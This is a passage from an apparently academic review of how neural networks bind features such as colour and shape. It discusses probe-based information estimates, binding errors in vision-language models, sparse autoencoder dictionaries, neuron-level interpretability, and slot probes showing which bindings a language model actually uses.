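If Z is the network's representation of the scene, its binding information is

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z),

the extrinsic information, in the sense of Oizumi and colleagues, that Z carries about O. It is extrinsic because an observer chooses the features and the combinations to ask about.

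Some of that information concerns features alone. Suppose a scene contains a square and a circle, one of them blue and the other either red or green, with all four possibilities equally likely. Then H(O) is 2 bits. A plain sum of features shows whether red or green is present but not which shape has it, so I(O;Z) is 1 bit even though the pairing is lost. To exclude such cases, Huang and colleagues subtract the feature information:

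I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z).

The subtraction works because O determines F, so the information Z carries about the objects equals the information it carries about the features plus what it adds once the features are known. In the example, I(F;Z) is also 1 bit, so the difference is 0.

Their main test used images with eight possible colours and eight possible shapes. Each image had 18 different objects, placed at random without overlap, which together used six of the colours and six of the shapes. For a given choice of colours and shapes, 8,058,525,440 sets of 18 combinations use all of them, so the uncertainty about the pairing is 32.9 bits. The test images used 131 different choices of colours and shapes, which adds 7.0 bits and brings H(O) to 39.9 bits.

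Huang and colleagues trained probes on DINOv2-Large to predict each entry of O, given the representation and the entries before it. The sum of a probe's losses over all entries estimates H(O|Z), and subtracting that sum from 39.9 bits gives the binding information. They estimated the feature information the same way. On the summary token, their quadratic feature probe had a loss of 1.6 bits, so it recovered 7.0 − 1.6 = 5.4 bits about the features. The attention probe, which reads all the patch tokens, recovered 5.8 bits.

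| Probe | Reads | Binding information | Beyond features | Share of the 32.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 5.7 bits | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | Summary token | 17.9 bits | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Deep network | Summary token | 19.4 bits | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| Attention | All patch tokens | 36.8 bits | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

The summary token retains at least a third of the information about which colour goes with which shape, but the linear probe recovers almost nothing beyond the individual features. Researchers who had tried only linear probes might have concluded that the token was an unstructured list of colours and shapes.

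The 0.3-bit figure depends on an uneven comparison, since it subtracts a quadratic probe's estimate of feature information from a linear probe's estimate of object information. A linear feature probe recovers only 2.6 bits, and subtracting that instead would leave 3.1 bits. Huang and colleagues use the same feature estimate for every probe on the summary token to compare those probes fairly. The 0.3 bits therefore means that the linear probe's total only slightly exceeds the feature information the quadratic probe finds, not that the linear probe detected no pairings.

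The estimates of binding information are lower bounds, because a probe's expected loss can't fall below the true H(O|Z). A better probe might find more information. The estimates depend a good deal on the probe's design, and the quadratic probe recovers 12.6 bits instead of 17.9 without access to the earlier entries of O. The figures beyond features are not strict bounds, because they subtract a second estimate that may also be too low.

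The result for the patch tokens strongly supports the view that separate tokens preserve bindings. For each possible object, the attention probe learns a query, uses it to weight the patches, and applies a quadratic readout to their weighted average. When the object was in the image, the highest weight almost always fell on one of its patches. The probe could therefore read each object at its location, without having to separate it from the other 17.

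However, the original image contains all 39.9 bits, and Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can add to the information in its input. A high figure for the patch tokens therefore means that the network has kept features together in a form that a fairly simple probe can read, not that it has joined features that were previously separate. Scholte and de Haan's claim that deep networks have no binding problem calls for the same caution, because it may hold for the patches but not for a summary made from them.

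The images also made separation easier, because no objects overlapped. In a test with three-dimensional shapes, Huang and colleagues combined the summary token with the average of all the patch tokens. They recovered 58.7% of the pairing information when the camera was placed high, but only 45.0% when it was placed low, where objects hid one another. With flat coloured shapes, a version of CLIP that divides the image into more patches retained 56.4%, compared with 47.7% for the standard version.

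### How the summary token might store the pairing

Huang and colleagues learned more about the format from a restricted quadratic probe. The ordinary version has a separate matrix for each of the 64 combinations. The restricted version has one matrix U for each colour and one matrix V for each shape, and it scores a red square as

(U_red x) · (V_square x) + a constant,

where x is the summary token's vector. It has to use the same projection for red whether it is looking for red squares or red circles. With a sixth of the parameters, it still recovered 15.5 of the 17.9 bits. The pairing is therefore stored in a way that lets the probe compare a colour's projection with a shape's projection.

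Several formats from earlier sections fit this result badly. A linear probe could read the pairing if each combination had its own direction, or if the vector held a tensor product of colour and shape. A vector of about a thousand dimensions has ample room for 64 combinations, so the probe should have found far more than it did if either format held most of the pairing. Marking an object by the strength of its features would not work either, because each colour in these images belongs to three objects on average and can't have three strengths at once.

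A format with markers would produce these results. Suppose that each colour and each shape has its own part of the vector, and that this part contains the markers of the objects that have the feature. With two objects and the markers (1, 0) and (0, 1), each scene can appear in two versions, depending on which object gets which marker:

| Scene | Red part | Blue part | Square part | Circle part | Red · square |
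|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The same, markers exchanged | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| The same, markers exchanged | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

The dot product of the red part and the square part is 1 exactly when the square is red. A linear probe can't detect this, because the first two rows add up to the same vector as the last two, so no choice of weights scores both of the first two above a threshold and both of the last two below it. If several objects share a colour, the colour's part holds the sum of their markers, and the dot product is the number of objects that have both features.

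Location would be a natural marker. The red part of the vector would then describe roughly where the red things are, and the square part where the squares are. Because the images place objects at random, these markers would change from image to image, which would make a linear probe fail. If this hypothesis is right, the outputs of U_red and V_square should change together when a red square moves to another part of the image.

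Huang and colleagues describe the format as a conjunctive encoding of objects. This slightly overstates the result, because the probe does the multiplication. The token may only pair colours with markers and shapes with markers, in which case the conjunction first appears in the probe. They say they didn't test whether the model uses any of this information, and a model's own way of reading the token might not be able to recover it.

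### Crowded scenes

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, usually pass the full set of patch tokens to a language model. If binding required only separate tokens, these models should rarely attach a colour to the wrong object.

Models from 2024 often did so. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 search tasks like those of Treisman and Gelade. When a single feature identified the target, as with a green circle among red ones, the models were always right, even with 50 other objects. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially with more.

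Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to describe scenes, and counted the sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form such a set, and could lead a model to wrongly report a yellow X. The models made more errors in scenes with more of these sets, so the number of objects didn't fully explain the errors. Splitting a scene into separate images improved performance. GPT-4v, for example, went from 85% to 100% at identifying all the features in a problem.

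These displays were arbitrary combinations, so Scholte and de Haan could reply that the results have little bearing on natural vision. But the errors undermine the claim that deep networks avoid the problem by their nature. Campbell and colleagues conclude instead that the models must be reusing the same representations of colours and shapes for different objects, because objects with unrelated representations would not interfere.

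Later work shows how objects can interfere with each other even when they have separate tokens. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL, a model with about 8 billion parameters, represents objects as more similar if they share a colour or shape. When the model searched for a target, it attended mainly to other objects that shared one of the target's features.

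Suppose a model has to find a green T among 49 other objects, and an attention head gives each object 5 points for every feature it shares with the target. The green T scores 10. If the other objects share no features with it, they each score 0 and the green T receives 99.8% of the attention. If they each share one feature with it, they score 5 and the green T receives only 75%. The head then copies a quarter of its content from the wrong objects and adds it to a single vector, where features from objects that had separate tokens can mix.

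Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, report that vision-language models bind features using spatial markers that don't depend on an object's content, and they trace binding errors to failures of these markers. The markers are the visual counterpart of binding IDs, but are based on location instead of order of mention.

One remedy is to process objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. The model then found targets in combinations absent from its training data, and it counted up to 15 objects after training on 10 or fewer. A version trained to answer immediately did well on familiar cases, but its accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts. In Molmo, a model that already points to objects, swapping the attention pattern for one object with that for another made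 the model write the second object's coordinates. The pointing therefore depends on an internal search and does more than format the answer. Pointing also restores separation by token, because each object gets its own stretch of text. However, the training was specific to each task, and even the pointing model struggled to count objects in real photographs.

Models tested in 2026 still confuse objects in ordinary photographs, where the objection about artificial displays doesn't apply. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used 524 images containing groups of three to six similar objects, such as cars or cups, and asked 9,580 questions about which object had which colour. They counted an error as misbinding if the wrong answer was true of another object in the group. Gemini-3.5-Flash misbound on 5.8% of all questions and Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9.3%, while five smaller open models ranged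 from 13.7% to 34.0%. Some of these errors may be misread colours that happened to match another object.

About 80% of the misbindings came from an object next to the right one, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that neighbours compete. But most groups have only three members, so a model that picked a wrong object at random would pick a neighbour about 60% of the time. Some of the questions also name a neighbour ("the car to the right of the red car"), which could account for part of the excess over chance.

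Denser scenes are much harder. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and models from the Gemini, Qwen and InternVL families on images where the target was surrounded by an average of nearly 48 other objects of the same kind. On real photographs, the best score was about 53% for questions about an object's attributes and 57% for counting. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested in each benchmark, so neither set of figures shows how often the best current models make these mistakes.

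Much of the difficulty in these scenes is finding the object. The questions identify it by long descriptions, such as a plant whose pot has yellow and white stripes. Marking the target in the image raised accuracy on attributes by about 15.5 points on average. But models also improved when Mundra and colleagues greyed out or removed the surrounding objects. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering did not reliably help, whereas extracting the relevant region of the image helped consistently.

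## Whether an activation has one correct breakdown into features

Most tests of binding start from a list of features that the researchers chose. Huang and colleagues looked for eight colours and eight shapes in DINOv2 because they had built their images from them. The network may use different features. It needs to bind "red" to "square" only if it represents them separately, rather than as a single "red square" feature. If both breakdowns fit the activations equally well, the phrase "the features that are bound" does not yet refer to a fact about the network.

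### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

Researchers who would rather not choose the features themselves usually train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe, an encoder turns the activation x into a list of strengths a, one for each dictionary entry. A decoder then turns the strengths back into an approximation of x:

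a = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Da + d.

E and D are learned matrices, and b, c and d are learned offsets. Each column of D is the direction of one entry, usually with length 1. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for using many entries at once. The researcher sets its weight, λ. A common variant, Top-K, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation.

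The training penalty influences which features the dictionary contains, so the dictionary isn't necessarily the network's own list of features, even though nobody supplies labels during training. For example, in a plane where (1, 0) is red and (0, 1) is square, the activation (1, 1) can be written as the sum of red and square.

| Entries used | Strengths | Reconstruction error | Sum of strengths |
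|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1, 0) and square (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Red square (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

Both breakdowns are exact, but the second has a lower penalty. If red squares are frequent in the training data, giving them their own entry therefore lowers the autoencoder's loss, whether or not the network treats them as a unit. With Top-K, the combined entry helps if k is 1 but has no advantage if k is 2.

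The combined entry also has drawbacks. A dictionary with only "red" and "red square" can't represent a square of another colour well, because strengths can't be negative. The closest it can get to (0, 1) is the red-square entry at strength 0.71, which leaves half of the squared length unexplained. With room for a third entry, the dictionary can keep "red", "square" and "red square". But the penalty is then lowest when a red square uses only the combined entry, so the "red" entry is inactive on red squares, even though they are red. Researchers call this feature absorption. In a related effect, feature splitting, several narrower entries in a larger dictionary replace a broad entry from a smaller one, such as "red square" and "red circle" in place of "red".

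An autoencoder's features can indicate a binding that the activation doesn't contain. With the earlier axes for red, blue, square and circle, a red square plus a blue circle gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does a blue square plus a red circle, so the vector doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. Suppose the dictionary has an entry for each of the four combinations as well as for each colour and shape. Using the four separate features gives a penalty of 4, while using "red square" and "blue circle" at strength 1.41 each gives only 2.83, so the penalty favours bound pairs. "Blue square" and "red circle" also give 2.83, so nothing favours the right pairs over the wrong ones. If red squares and blue circles were common in training and the other two combinations rare, the dictionary might contain only the common pairs, and the autoencoder would then use them for both scenes. An active "red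 square" entry is therefore poor evidence of binding until someone has tested it on scenes with the colours exchanged.

### Duplicated and missing features

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, considered what a dictionary would contain if a network did bind its features within one vector. In the mechanism they discuss at most length, the network multiplies each object's features by a matrix for the object's role and adds up the results:

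r = Ax + By.

If r = Ax + By, where x is red + square and y is blue + circle, then r is A red + A square + B blue + B circle. Swapping the colours gives A blue + A square + B red + B circle, which is a different vector, so r preserves which colour goes with which shape.

If A and B are random rotations in a space of many dimensions, A red and B red are nearly perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors would probably give each its own entry, so its dictionary would list red twice. With m features and three roles, it could have 3m entries. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A record of binding should contain information such as "red in the first role", so the duplicates aren't errors. But the dictionary doesn't show that the two entries share a colour. An observer would need to know the matrices to see that.

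Echoes could also mislead an experimenter. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one, so the model has one direction for toxicity in the current word and another for toxicity in the previous word. A probe trained on activations from a harmless final word would learn the second direction. If the next word depends mostly on the first direction, removing the second would do little to make the output less toxic.

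Dictionaries may also miss relational information altogether. Researchers usually label an entry by the texts that activate it most. A binding ID has no fixed content, so its top examples would seem unrelated, and a researcher might discard the entry as uninterpretable. A relation between two tokens is even harder to find, because a dictionary trained on one vector at a time has no entry for how two vectors compare.

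Wattenberg and Viégas described their analysis as speculative. Two later results make the duplicates more plausible. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg rebuilt OthelloGPT's 192 probe directions from a smaller set of vectors, and McCoy and colleagues needed a different vector for "polite" in each role when they edited GPT-OSS. Neither result shows how many entries of an ordinary sparse autoencoder are duplicates of one another.

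There is less evidence about missing features, and it is mixed. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers who compared dictionary entries with the J-space found that most entries lie outside it and mainly represent low-level syntax and bookkeeping. Dictionaries therefore capture some bookkeeping, but the comparison didn't establish whether this includes binding IDs. Shi and colleagues also report that a linear map from the activation can predict part of the reconstruction error, and that larger dictionaries mostly reconstruct activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. The error is therefore not just random noise, but neither finding shows that it contains bindings.

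### A separate code for combinations

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) suggests that the part of an activation missing from a breakdown into features has a function. In this proposal, a network compresses two codes into the same activations, one for which features are present ("feature identity") and one for how they combine ("feature integration"). For instance, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety.

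To test the idea, Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 entries on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, together with a component that uses the entries' strengths to compute a correction, which is added to the reconstruction. The correction has a linear part, which is another weighted sum of the strengths, and a nonlinear part made of products of pairs. Two entries with strengths f₁ and f₂ contribute a nonlinear term proportional to f₁f₂, which is zero unless both are active. Joint training lowered the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162.

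Most of that gain doesn't need a second code. The decoder already computes a weighted sum of the strengths, and adding another weighted sum of the same strengths only changes the weights, so a better decoder could provide everything the linear part does. Claflin also measured how far the model's predictions drifted when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. The linear part alone reduced the drift by 50.9%, and both parts together reduced it by 51.9%.

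The nonlinear part is more relevant to binding, and Claflin did find an effect there. Changing the strength of one integration feature altered the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that depended on the combination of the two (p = 0.027). However, Claflin chose that feature from 7,500 because it responded strongly to the same experimental conditions, so the p-value is modest support.

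Even if the proposal is right, products of features can't restore a pairing that the list of features has lost, though they can represent what a set of features means together. Suppose the four entries are red, blue, square and circle. All four are active at strength 1 in both of our scenes, so every product of two strengths is also 1, and the correction is the same for both scenes.

### Why dictionaries disagree

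Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when only the random seed differs. Shi and colleagues cite work in which entries from a dictionary of one size broke down into combinations of entries from a dictionary of another size, which makes it hard to treat either set as the basic units. Recognisable labels do not help identify the basic units either. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues review, a language model's predictions of when each entry would be active, based on a short description of the entry, scored 0.90 for a trained dictionary and 0.87 for one whose directions had stayed at their random starting values.

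Some of the disagreement may be harmless. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that many concepts lie along curved surfaces, or manifolds, instead of single directions. In Llama 3.1-8B, the days of the week form a circle, and colours form a bowl-shaped surface arranged by hue and lightness. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to the centre of the "Thursday" points, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the intermediate points also affect the output.

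A sparse autoencoder can cover such a shape with many entries, each responsible for a small patch. Suppose hues lie on a circle and the dictionary has twelve entries, spaced 30 degrees apart. Every hue is then within 15 degrees of an entry, so the nearest entry alone can account for at least 93% of the squared length of the hue's vector. Rotating all twelve entries by 10 degrees gives a dictionary that covers the circle equally well but shares no entries with the first. Two training runs could therefore represent the same circle with entirely different entries.

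In tests on artificial data with known shapes, Bhalla and colleagues found that single entries served unrelated shapes when too few entries were active. When too many were active, redundant entries became active together and lost their specificity, which the researchers call dilution. The autoencoders they trained on real activations mostly ended up with a fragmented mixture of whole shapes and tiles. Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of entries that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and treating the group as the unit.

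This is encouraging for claims about binding. If a square's colour is a point on the surface for colours, one dictionary may list it as "crimson" and another as "scarlet", but both can match the same point to the square. The same reasoning doesn't help with "red square", where one dictionary may have a single entry for colour and shape together and another may have two separate entries. These dictionaries differ in which surfaces they imply, and rearranging the features on one surface doesn't resolve that difference.

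### When the breakdown is unique

The most direct attempt to settle that kind of disagreement is Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, each with a strength of zero or more. They add two conditions:

- No combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. This ensures that two different short sums never give the same activation.
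- Every set of K features occurs together in some inputs, with enough variety in their strengths that the resulting lists of strengths don't all fall into a few smaller subspaces.

Suppose a rival dictionary also satisfies the first condition and describes every activation exactly. Peng and colleagues proved that it must be the same dictionary in a different order if it has the same M and K, if it uses fewer entries per activation, or if it has fewer entries in total and uses less than twice as many per activation. A smaller dictionary must therefore sometimes use at least twice as many entries per activation as the original.

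Their illustration is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort when the two appear together. But to describe a tree standing alone, the person needs a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Keeping "tree" and "sidewalk" as separate words would have been better. The worked example with the plane has the same structure, since "red square" is useful until a square of another colour appears.

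The first condition also excludes the invented bindings. The four combined directions satisfy

red square + blue circle − blue square − red circle = 0,

so they cancel out, and no dictionary that contains all four meets the condition once K is 2 or more. Nor can a dictionary contain "red", "square" and their exact sum as three entries. But a network might give "red square" a direction that is not a sum of other features, as in a code with one axis per combination. The theory then allows "red square" as a feature in its own right. So under these assumptions the question of one feature or two has an answer, and the answer depends on the network's geometry, not on the observer's taste.

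The theorem's assumptions are strong, and no body of text contains every combination of K features. If red things were always square and squares always red, no method could separate the two features from the activations alone. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit for features that always occur together. They also stress that the theorem doesn't show that any real model has atomic features. Such a strong conclusion could even be a reason to doubt the premise.

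If atomic features exist, an autoencoder too small to represent them all should still recover the most common ones, provided its sparsity is well chosen. The features of a small dictionary should then reappear in all larger ones, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions by training dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every one of the five larger sizes. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the figure was 0% in most cases and never more than 15%.

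The theory also predicts that splitting should reverse. A broad feature may vanish when narrower features replace it in a larger dictionary, but it should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both. Peng and colleagues found cases of this in three hierarchies, including a geographical one, and the two largest dictionaries had the best recovery at every level.

These results weaken the case that dictionaries are arbitrary, but about 30% of the smaller dictionaries' features have no lasting match. Regularities in the texts could also produce stable features, whatever the model does with them. An embedding model's output summarizes a text, while a language model's residual stream also carries markers and other intermediate results, which may not form a sparse sum of this kind.

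Shi and colleagues review other theorems that support the same conclusion. Some guarantee recovery of the true features under explicit assumptions about how the activations arise. Others show that the usual training objectives have solutions that miss the true features unless the features are very sparse. One positive result relies on the algorithm choosing the inputs to a function and observing the outputs, instead of working from a fixed collection of activations.

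### Neurons as a basis that the network supplies

Another possibility is that the network already provides a dictionary in its neurons. Each neuron in an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to its own input, which fixes the axes except for the order in which we number them. For example, if two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate the axes 45 degrees clockwise, apply ReLU along the new axes and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again, because the vector points along one of the new axes. The rotated network therefore computes a different function.

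Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as the network's most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs. Work published in late 2026 challenges this. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

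These percentages depend on what counts as a single job, as Cammarata says. Zhang, Lin and colleagues generalize the point by treating a concept as a set of inputs. The inputs that activate a neuron are then already a concept, and the neuron looks mixed only relative to concepts that people have words for. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

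*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., November 2026) gave more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" MLPs. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, though some were mixed. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage was random text or one in which the neuron fires.

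The sparsity result comes from one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how sparsity varies across 23 models. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. The largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token because it has far more neurons in total. So as models grow, a description of what they do with one token may get longer even as each item in it gets clearer.

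Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them, and found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1-8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks mixed if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. Even a neuron this readable may reveal little about binding, because the vector for "John" doesn't record which John the text is about. If the model keeps track of that, it must do so elsewhere.

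The case for identification from inside is stronger for the neuron basis than for a learned dictionary, because the network's nonlinearity selects the axes, no researcher sets a penalty, and the axes meet Ma and Kanai's condition that a property must survive renaming. But the network determines only the division into units, and observers still supply the descriptions. The units also may not match the features in a question about binding, since a network could use one neuron for red squares or spread red over fifty neurons.

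### From neurons to the residual stream

Bindings between tokens pass through the residual stream, whose axes do not correspond to neurons. But each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. These vectors form a dictionary that needs no separate training. In the companion piece, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, which suggests that the layers share a vocabulary.

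Someone who records every neuron's activation can break down the MLP layers' contribution to the residual stream exactly, but the resulting vector doesn't preserve that breakdown. If each layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, a model with 32 layers has 128 neurons per dimension. Infinitely many patterns of neuron activity would then add up to the same vector, even without counting contributions from attention heads and the embedding. Later layers receive only the total, so they respond in the same way to all of these patterns.

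Later layers can distinguish activations only along the directions they read. In an MLP layer, each neuron's input weights set a direction for reading from the residual stream, and its output weights set a direction for writing to it. The directions written need not match the directions that later neurons read. For example, one neuron might write "red square" to the stream as a single vector, while later neurons read its colour and shape separately. "Red square" would then count as one feature by the directions written but two by the directions read.

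Attention heads, which do the matching in the experiments on binding IDs, constrain the breakdown into features less. A head matches vectors using only the dot products of its queries and keys. Ignoring position information, multiplying all the queries by any invertible matrix M and all the keys by the inverse of its transpose would leave every score unchanged. The head therefore determines which pairs of residual-stream vectors match and how strongly, but not the axes along which a marker would break down into parts.

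## Whether the network uses the bindings that a probe can read

Attention heads determine which vectors match, but a probe can also read pairings that no later layer responds to. In the late 2010s, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) urges caution about what to conclude from the presence of such information. For bindings, the best evidence comes from *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026). It shows that a language model contains a record of who has which trait and uses it for some questions but not others, although a probe can read the relevant facts from the record in every case.

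### Two entities on one token

After "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the vector at the last full stop might describe only Bob, or it might still carry Alice's height. A single linear probe for "tall" is a poor way to find out, because the model could use one direction for "this character is tall" and another for "the previous character is tall". Bogdan and Lindsey's probe therefore has several sets of weights, called slots. For an activation h, slot k gives every trait a score:

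z_k = W_kᵀh.

For each entity e in the text, a learned router R_e turns the same activation into weights for the slots:

α_e = softmax(R_eᵀh).

The predicted probabilities for that entity's trait are then

p_e = softmax(α_e,1 z₁ + α_e,2 z₂ + …).

On Bob's tokens, Alice's router can select a slot for previous entities while Bob's router selects one for current entities. The slots and routers learn these roles during training, which adjusts them together to predict the traits of all the entities mentioned so far.

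Bogdan and Lindsey trained the probe on 10,000 prompts, each containing four sentences about each of eight characters. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty. They took the activations at the full stops from layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly. It also did well on the previous character and the first character in the list, but much worse on the others. Accuracy over all predictions was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

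One slot specialised in the current entity and another in the previous one, and their weights had a correlation of only 0.11. Traits with similar weights in one slot often had dissimilar weights in the other (the two tables of similarities had a correlation of 0.34), so the previous-entity slot isn't just a rotated copy of the current-entity slot. Kriegeskorte and Douglas's warning about reading too much into a probe's weights applies here too, but the figures show that a probe trained on current entities would miss most of what the token holds about the previous one.

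### Four questions about Alice

To find out whether the model uses this second record, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave", with another character at each end. They ran four tests of 200 trials each.

In one test, the model had to say who came after Alice in a list. The researchers also ran the model on a second list in which Alice and Carol had changed places, so that David followed Alice. They then copied the activations of Bob's and David's sentences from the second run into the first. Both sentences had the same words in each run, but the copied activations for David recorded Alice as the previous entity. The model's answer shifted from Bob towards David. Copying only the attention keys had more effect than copying only the values, which suggests that attention heads select the token whose previous entity is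 Alice.

In another test, the model had to say whether any neighbours had opposite traits. For each trait the preceding character could have, the researchers averaged the activations at a trait word. They used averages rather than copying activations from a list with a conflict, because Bob's tokens in such a list might already encode the conflict. At the word "cool", they added the average for a preceding character who is uncool and subtracted the average for one who is tall. This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse change made it less likely. The effect appeared when they changed the input to the MLP layers but not when they changed the keys and values, so the MLP layers seem to compare the two characters at Bob's tokens.

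The model did not use the record for simpler questions. When the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, the researchers started from a list with no tall characters and copied in activations from a list in which Alice was tall. Copying the activations on Alice's own tokens pushed the answer towards "yes", but copying those on Bob's tokens, which recorded that the previous character was tall, had almost no effect. Likewise, when the model had to name the tall character, exchanging the traits on the characters' own tokens changed the name, but exchanging them on the next characters' tokens did not.

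Whether a network uses a binding depends on the task, as the exchanges by Steele and colleagues had already suggested. A claim that a network binds "tall" to Alice at a given token is therefore incomplete without the task for which the network uses that binding.

### When one word needs two bindings

In most texts, a model can avoid this limitation by attending to Alice's own tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey looked for sentences that would make this difficult, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then has to complete a statement such as "Bob is the one who prepares". Neither verb in the first sentence has an object until the word "food", so the model has to bind Alice to preparing food and Bob to consuming it at the same word.

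Each pair of sentences supports four questions, and a model could do fairly well on them with only half the bindings. If it attached one subject and verb to "food" and one to "drinks", it would answer two questions correctly and the other two at chance, for an expected score of (2 + 2 × ½)/4 = 75%. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore don't count scores up to 75% as success.

Two control versions gave the same facts without the bottleneck. One used a separate sentence for each fact, and most models were nearly perfect on it. The other put the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", so a model could store one binding at each name. Models did substantially better on this version than on the original, which suggests that their errors came from the shared word rather than the vocabulary or the questions.

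On the original sentences, Qwen3-32B barely beat chance, and larger open models such as Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1 often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly answered correctly, and within each family the stronger model did better. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro now have successors, so the failures are specific to older or smaller models and aren't a general limit of transformers.

It is unclear how the successful models do this. They might have a direction for each combination of subject and verb, put each pair in its own slot, or store one of the bindings at the next token. They might also use elimination, since each person in these sentences prepares one thing and consumes the other. A model that knows Alice consumes drinks could infer that she prepares food. A high score therefore doesn't prove that one token holds two bindings that later layers can retrieve. The test also required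 an immediate answer, whereas a model that reasons in writing first can restate the sentence as two separate facts.

### Right bindings behind wrong answers

If a network ignores some readable bindings, a probe should sometimes recover the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) reports such cases. Its prompts set KEY1 to a word such as "apple" and later set KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and then ask for KEY1. At a distance of 256 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 20% of trials. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the right word on the trials in which the model chose the wrong one from a set of about 50. Using the final layer, the probe had an accuracy of 0.739, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. At 512 tokens, the model was never right, and the probe's accuracy was 0.390.

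Karim and colleagues describe the gap with two quantities. If V is the correct value, H the final activation and Y the model's choice among the candidates, the available information is I(V;H) and the used information is I(V;Y). I(V;Y) can't exceed I(V;H), because Y depends on V only through H. But I(V;Y) is itself a correlation that an observer measures, and it can't be used to determine which part of H produced the answer.

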